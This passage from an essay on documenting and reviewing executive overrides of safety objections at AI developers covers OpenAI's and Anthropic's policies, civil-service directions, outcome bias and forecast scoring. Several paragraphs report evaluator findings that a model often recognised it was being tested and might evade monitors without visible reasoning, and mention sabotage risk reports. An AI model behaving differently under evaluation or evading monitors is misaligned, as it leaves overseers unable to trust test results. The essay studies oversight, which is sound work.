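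OpenAI used almost the same sentence for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two models it rated below Critical, so this looks like standard wording. For those two, it did report one SAG finding, that the evidence was sufficient to place them below the Critical threshold. There is no sign that the SAG opposed Astra's release, and OpenAI's account of the decision mentions no dissent, vote or staff objection. The lack of any mention is weak evidence of agreement, because OpenAI has never committed to publishing dissents and would probably have written the same account whether or not anyone dissented.

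Outside testers' doubts were published. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In about half of the samples at the highest setting, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thought the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning down, Astra could handle mathematics problems about 31 minutes long, against under 4 minutes for Sol. The institute was unable to test whether Astra could use this ability to evade monitors while working as an agent.

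These caveats bear directly on OpenAI's main reason for releasing the model, and the company deserves credit for publishing them. But in the card, both groups commented on the evidence without giving a view on whether to launch.

### Rules that a reader can take two ways

OpenAI's own rules may not be clear enough for an outsider to tell whether a launch broke them. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. But the next column of the same table describes the danger in terms of models that also have "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out long plans without a person directing them. A reader could conclude either that the High rating alone triggers the requirement or that the model must also have Long-range Autonomy.

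The difference has mattered since February 2026, when OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. If the rule requires both abilities, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's internal judgement of whether the model has long-range autonomy. That ability has no settled test, and OpenAI lists it among those that need more research before it can fully track them. A staff member who objected that the safeguards were missing could be right on one reading and wrong on the other, and executives could overrule the objection without believing that they had broken any rule.

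OpenAI's 2025 rule for Critical models raises a similar difficulty. It called for halting further development until the company had specified safeguard standards for that level, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached it. Astra reached it while the 2025 version was still in place. OpenAI paused some training, strengthened its protections and described them publicly, which may well be what the rule was for. But a description of one model's protections isn't a standard, so outsiders can see what OpenAI did and still can't check whether it was enough.

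### Anthropic's risk reports

Under the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It gave up that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. Anthropic can still pause when it thinks that is right.

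A researcher who thought the safeguards inadequate could once point to a rule that required a pause, but now has to persuade colleagues that the risks outweigh the benefits. Anthropic has committed to writing regular Risk Reports with its reasoning on whether its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. It publishes these reports with some redactions.

Weighing benefits is closer to the expected-cost comparison than OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk, because it openly counts the losses from delay. It also gives executives more discretion, since almost any launch has benefits they can cite. Outsiders can more easily check an objection that a rule was breached than one that weighs the same facts differently.

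The timing of the reports is a weakness. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticises them for following a cycle of three to six months that doesn't match model releases. If a report comes out months after a launch, its writers already know whether anything went wrong, and the experiments on outcome bias suggest that this will influence their account. Anthropic also publishes other safety documents, and in May 2026 it refined how it updates the risks of individual models between reports.

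Anthropic's arrangements for outside review are stronger than OpenAI's in one respect. According to the change log published by Anthropic (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, gained the power in April to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. OpenAI's leadership, by contrast, appoints the members of the SAG. For models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic promises a review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

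In February 2026, Anthropic handled a doubtful threshold sensibly. It judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of AI research ability at which its policy required a written case about the danger of the model pursuing its own aims. But it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked, so it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway and published a version of it. The report is a safeguard in case the company's judgement was wrong, much like the older GPT-4o that OpenAI's testers kept in reserve.

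Anthropic has also recorded small breaches of its policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, and then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It reasoned that tight deadlines lead to rushed tests, a problem OpenAI's staff had complained about with GPT-4o. But Anthropic was judging its own lapses, and the longer interval also makes a delayed test less likely to breach the policy.

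Since February 2026, Anthropic's employees have been able to ask whether something might violate the policy without making a formal report. Some Nuclear Regulatory Commission employees avoided formal dissent because they feared the consequences, so an informal route could bring out concerns that nobody would otherwise raise. These exchanges will help a later reviewer only if somebody writes down the question and the answer.

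## What a record needs so that an override can be judged on its reasoning

Government departments in the UK write down some of their overrides. The senior civil servant in each department, the permanent secretary, answers personally for how it spends public money. If a minister wants to spend it in a way the permanent secretary thinks is unlawful, improper or wasteful, the permanent secretary should object in writing and ask for a written order, called a *ministerial direction*. The Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Ministerial Directions in Northern Ireland* (2023) explains that the minister can go ahead, usually giving reasons, but then answers to the legislature for the decision in the permanent secretary's place. The permanent secretary has four weeks to send both documents to the public auditor. *Public spending* (2021), the UK government's guidance, says departments should publish directions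 online as soon as possible unless secrecy serves the public better.

Northern Ireland also requires a second approval, usually from the finance minister, but overrides there have not been rare. Ministers issued 69 directions between January 2020 and October 2022, compared with 26 in England, although most of the 69 concerned the pandemic. The Northern Ireland Audit Office found that some departments had sent late or incomplete papers, and that no legislative committee had examined the latest 14 directions because the Assembly had collapsed.

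An AI developer could copy most of this, but a launch record also needs forecasts, because the two sides usually disagree about how likely the harm is.

### What to write down

The record should quote the objection in the objector's own words, beside the reason for overruling it. A reader with both texts could have quickly seen that Thiokol's managers hadn't answered their engineers' point about the cold O-rings. The record should also list the evidence that existed when the decision was made, because hindsight bias will later make the warning signs seem clearer than they were.

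Each side should give a probability for the same harm by the same date. "Serious misuse" is too vague, because the two sides could disagree afterwards about whether it had happened. The executive should also quantify what would be lost by delaying and list the alternatives. The FDA's reviewers, for example, wanted a trial of a higher dose of eteplirsen, an option that would be missing from a record that listed only "approve" and "reject".

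An override usually rests on one factual claim, such as that a filter works or that a crew could shelter on a space station. The executive should state that claim and say what finding would reverse the decision, in terms specific enough to check, unlike Woodcock's "meaningful increase" in dystrophin. The record should also describe the fallback and the monitoring staff would use to decide when to switch to it.

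The last entries are the name of the person who decided and the time the company locked the file. Someone outside the management chain should hold a copy. Otherwise an executive can rewrite the reasons after a disaster, or the forecast after a success, to make the decision look better.

### An invented record

The record below is invented and uses the running example, in which delay costs $20 million, the feared loss is $500 million, and a 1% risk remains after the delay.

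| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objection | "The filter stops blocking hacking requests after about 50 messages. Don't launch until it holds." |
| Evidence on the day | The previous filter failed in 3 of 20 long conversations. The new one blocked all 520 short test prompts. Nobody has tried it in long conversations. |
| Harm to forecast | A loss of at least $500 million within 12 months of launch, which an outside investigator traces to hacking help from the model in a long conversation |
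| Probability if the launch goes ahead | Tester 10%, executive 1% |
| Delay | Four weeks, at $5 million a week. Threshold: 5%. |
| Alternatives | Launch without the hacking features: no, because customers want them. Spend a day testing long conversations first: no, because the launch date is public. |
| Claim on which the override rests | The new filter holds in long conversations. Chance that it fails: tester 80%, executive 10%. |
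| What would reverse the decision | Anyone reproduces the failure in the launched version |
| Fallback and monitoring | Staff can switch off the hacking features within an hour. Software checks one long conversation in 100. The $500 million allows for this. |
| Decided by | The chief product officer, whose bonus depends partly on this quarter's sales |
| Locked | 1 March, 18:00, the evening before launch. The board's safety committee has a copy. |

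Waiting has an expected cost of $25 million, as before. Launching has an expected cost of $5 million using the executive's figure and $50 million using the tester's. People could argue for weeks about which of them is the better judge of danger.

The executive and the tester nearly agree on how dangerous a broken filter would be. If the loss can come only through this flaw, the executive's estimates imply a 10% chance of loss if the filter is broken (1% divided by 10%), and the tester's imply 12.5% (10% divided by 80%). Almost the whole dispute is about whether the filter works, which staff could find out in a day.

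So rejecting the test was a mistake on the executive's own figures. A day's delay costs about $0.7 million. If the test is reliable, there is a 10% chance that it finds the flaw and the company then pays $25 million to wait and repair it. Testing first therefore has an expected cost of about $3.2 million, against $5 million for launching untested. Testing is still better if it would catch the flaw at least about three times in ten. The tester should prefer it too, because for the tester its expected cost is $20.7 million, against $25 million for a full delay. Running the test in the first days after launch might have been cheaper still, but the executive didn't plan that either.

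A reviewer can reach this verdict without knowing whether anyone ever exploited the filter.

### Reviewing the record before the result is known

Reviewers who know the result will probably let it affect their verdict, even when their only job is to judge the method. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version. According to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, they also gave its methods section a higher average score (8.24 versus 7.53) and found about half as many errors in it, although the methods sections were identical. A separate experiment with 127 conference reviewers, reported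 in Discover Magazine, also found higher ratings for the version with a statistically significant result.

Some journals avoid the problem by offering Registered Reports, a format in which they review the question and methods and decide whether to publish before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Early review probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because researchers choose the format themselves and may use it for ideas they doubt. Still, it is hard to believe that psychologists' first hypotheses are right 96% of the time.

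*Preventing the ends from justifying the means* describes another method, in which reviewers judge a finished study without seeing its results. This would be difficult for AI launches. Anyone qualified to review the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, already knows that it flattered people. Developers should therefore copy Registered Reports and have a panel read each override record within days of the launch, before anyone knows whether it will do harm. The panel will then also see careless overrides that turn out to be harmless.

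A later review is still useful for checking whether the factual claims were true. It should include harmless launches, so that reviewers can tell whether the faults they find in the harmful ones are unusual. Bjellmo, Hjelle and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery*, examined Norwegian hospital births in which the baby was not lying head down. They compared 19 births after which the baby died with 29 in which the baby survived. Four obstetricians, two of whom knew the outcomes, concluded that care had been suboptimal in 37% of the births that ended in death and 7% of the others.

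The blinding was incomplete, however. An obstetrician who knew the results wrote the summaries for the two who didn't, and all four settled the final verdicts together. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* warns about the first problem, because a person who knows the result may overstate or understate details in the file. An override panel should therefore read the locked record itself, not a later summary. Bjellmo's team also asked the blind reviewers to predict whether each baby had died. An override panel could similarly guess how the override turned out, and if its members were nearly always right, the organisers should check whether the file had given the result away.

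One reviewer isn't enough to judge an override's reasoning. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, gave 30 physicians the same training and the same 319 reports of patients who had fared badly after leaving hospital. Each physician judged whether medical care had caused the problem. One blamed care in 7% of the cases and another in 68%, and there was no case in which all 30 did. Typical agreement between two physicians was 0.26 on the *kappa* scale, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

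Nobody knew the correct answers, so Forster and colleagues estimated them from the pattern of agreement among reviewers. By their estimate, an average reviewer caught 64% of the cases in which care was at fault and wrongly flagged 17% of the rest. Suppose override reviewers are about as reliable, and one override in five is badly reasoned.

| Reviewers who independently call the override badly reasoned | Chance that they are right |
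|---|---|
| One of one | 48% |
| Two of two | 78% |
| Three of three | 93% |

Physicians determining the cause of an illness are doing a different task from a panel judging an argument, so these figures are only a guide. They still suggest that a developer should use at least three reviewers, have them write their verdicts separately, and record how the verdicts split.

### Scoring the forecasts

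Over many decisions, the company can also check how accurate the probabilities were. The usual method is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Result | Tester's score (forecast 10%) | Executive's score (forecast 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.10² = 0.01 | 0.01² = 0.0001 |
| Harm | 0.90² = 0.81 | 0.99² = 0.98 |

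The executive scores better than the tester by about 0.01 if the launch is harmless, but worse by 0.17 if it is harmful. If each repeated their forecast over a long series of comparable launches, the tester would score better overall when more than 5.5% of them caused harm.

Twenty launches wouldn't settle it. The tester needs at least two harmful launches in 20 to score better than the executive. Even if 10% is exactly right, there is a 39% chance of fewer than two, and the executive would then score better with an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten. After 100 launches, the chance of the executive scoring better falls to about 6%.

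The Brier score also penalises people too lightly for underestimating rare disasters. With one harmful launch in 20, the executive's average is 0.049, slightly better than the tester's 0.050, yet, as calculated earlier, that record favours the tester's figure by 1.6 to 1. When harm occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score (0.98 and 0.998), despite the tenfold difference between them. The *logarithmic score*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, separates them more clearly, and it puts the tester ahead in this example. An executive who forecasts 0% gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score if harm occurs. A developer that worries about rare harms should report both scores.

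In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on how to judge intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) point out that anyone can look accurate by predicting no rain in Phoenix on a summer day. Comparing two people's scores only on events they both forecast prevents this. Tetlock and Mellers also describe forecasters who defend exaggerating a danger on the grounds that missing it would be much worse than a false alarm. The threshold in an override record already allows for the size of the loss, so a tester who also inflates the probability counts the loss twice, and the exaggeration will eventually show in the scores.

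A launch also raises questions that can be settled sooner, such as whether a filter will fail a test. If it fails, the tester's 80% forecast of failure scores 0.04 and the executive's 10% scores 0.81, where lower is better. If it holds, the scores are 0.64 and 0.01. Staff can ask ten such questions about one launch. They can settle many of them even if the executives heed the objection and delay, which leaves forecasts about the launch itself impossible to score.

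### Whether answering to reviewers improves the decision

A record could also improve the decision itself, if executives think harder when they know that someone will read their reasons. The evidence on this is mixed. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when having to justify a judgment reduces people's biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found a case where it made them worse. People who had to justify their predictions let irrelevant details weaken those predictions more than other people did. A record with 40 pages of background could have a similar effect on whoever has to write it.

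Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on all three of these publications, told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability don't help. People think more self-critically when they expect to answer to people they respect whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend an earlier statement. An executive should therefore start the record before announcing a view. Woodcock announced hers too early. The developer could also choose the panel at random from a pool of both cautious and impatient people after the record is locked, so that the executive can't write it to please the panel.

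Psychologists have also compared *process accountability*, in which people answer for how they decided, with *outcome accountability*, in which they answer for the result. An override panel depends on process accountability. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments with 1,080 people and found no clear difference overall. Process accountability led to better performance on simple tasks and outcome accountability on complex ones. The result for complex tasks is only weak evidence against judging launches by their reasoning. Launches are complex, but the tasks classed as complex in the study scored only 2 or 3 on a scale that runs to 9, and results varied widely even among those. de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment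 process and performance*, also dispute the view that process accountability is always better.

These experiments mostly measured how well people predicted or negotiated when they soon learned the result. The results of a launch may take years to appear, and any single result is mostly luck. It makes sense to have a panel judge the reasons for each override and to score people's forecasts only over a long series. Tetlock and Mellers describe similar hybrids in finance, where traders can earn a lot by being right but can lose their jobs for making "too much money" through forbidden risks. They also note that accuracy scores can protect a dissenter who was unpopular but right, which a panel's approval of the executive's reasoning would not do.

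### How courts judge directors

American courts already judge many business decisions by how directors made them. Under the *business judgment rule*, which Delaware courts have developed in most detail, a judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Shareholders who sue over a loss have to rebut that presumption, and the loss alone is not enough to rebut it.

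Directors can also lose in court over a decision that looks profitable. In 1980 the board of Trans Union agreed to sell the company for $55 a share, when the shares had been trading at about $38. The directors decided in two hours, without a written study of the company's value. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves properly.

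The rule is still lenient, as its reputation suggests. Carelessness counts against directors only if it amounts to gross negligence, and in 1986, after an outcry over that case, Delaware let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, which many did. Courts have reason to be lenient, since few people would serve as directors if an ordinary misjudgment could ruin them. An override panel doesn't award damages, so it can ask for more than the absence of gross negligence.

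The rule also protects directors less when they stand to gain personally from a decision, which is a good reason for the invented record to mention the chief product officer's bonus. The rule concerns what directors owe to their company and its shareholders, but most of the people a dangerous model hurts are outside the company, so an override could easily pass a court's test and still be a bad decision for everyone else.

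### Objections to keeping such records

Company lawyers will dislike a file in which a senior tester puts the chance of a $500 million loss at 10%, because if the loss happens, the victims' lawyers will ask for that file and use the number in court. Staff may then learn to write nothing specific, or lawyers may write the record for them and leave out anything that could hurt the company later. This is a serious problem, and nobody seems to have measured how large it would be at an AI developer.

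Ministerial directions show that officials put objections in writing when they know an auditor will read them. But doing so protects civil servants, because responsibility passes to the minister. The Northern Ireland Audit Office suggests that requests for a direction can be a sign that officials are avoiding risk. A tester at a company has no such protection unless the company provides it, so the record should state that the named decider, not the objector, is responsible for the launch.

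A dispute can become public even if the company keeps no record of its reasoning. The two OpenAI employees' emails about monitoring reached reporters, along with a reply about staying on schedule. If the executives had a better reason, a dated record could have shown it. Such a record carries risk for a company, but it also helps a company with good reasons defend its decision. Executives with bad reasons won't volunteer to keep one, so a board or regulator would have to require it.

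The probabilities are in a sense made up, as other critics will point out, and an executive who writes "1%" may only mean "I'm not worried". But the decision requires little precision. With a threshold of 5%, the executive only has to say whether the risk is above or below it, so a range such as "0.5% to 3%" is enough. Writing "low" is no more honest, because a reader can't tell whether it means 1% or 10%, which in this example lead to opposite decisions. If the range straddles the threshold, the executive should say so and look for a quick test.

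Good paperwork can also make a bad decision look sound. Tetlock and Mellers report the fear that process accountability will turn into "Potemkin-village facades", rituals that exist to deflect outside critics. Compliance doesn't prove that a decision was good. In the Norwegian births, every hospital delivery had followed the national guidelines of its time, including those in which the reviewers found the care suboptimal. In the invented record, the executive revealed the flaw in the decision by admitting to having rejected a one-day test, which a more deceptive executive would have left out.

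The tester who objected should be able to read the whole record and add to it before the company locks it, because they will remember the test that the executive turned down. The panel should also have someone check the claim the override rests on. The panel would learn more from running 100 long conversations through the filter than from a well-written record, and an executive who expects that check has a reason to run it first.

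No developer launches enough models to score anyone's forecasts of disaster, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A panel can still judge reasons one launch at a time, and questions about filters and monitors that can be answered quickly will build up a track record within a year or two. Developers could also pool their forecasts through an outside body. But a tester who is good at predicting whether a filter will fail isn't necessarily good at predicting whether a terrorist will use the gap. For harms that might happen once in 1,000 launches, the panel will never be able to tell from the scores who was right, and will have only the reasons to judge by.
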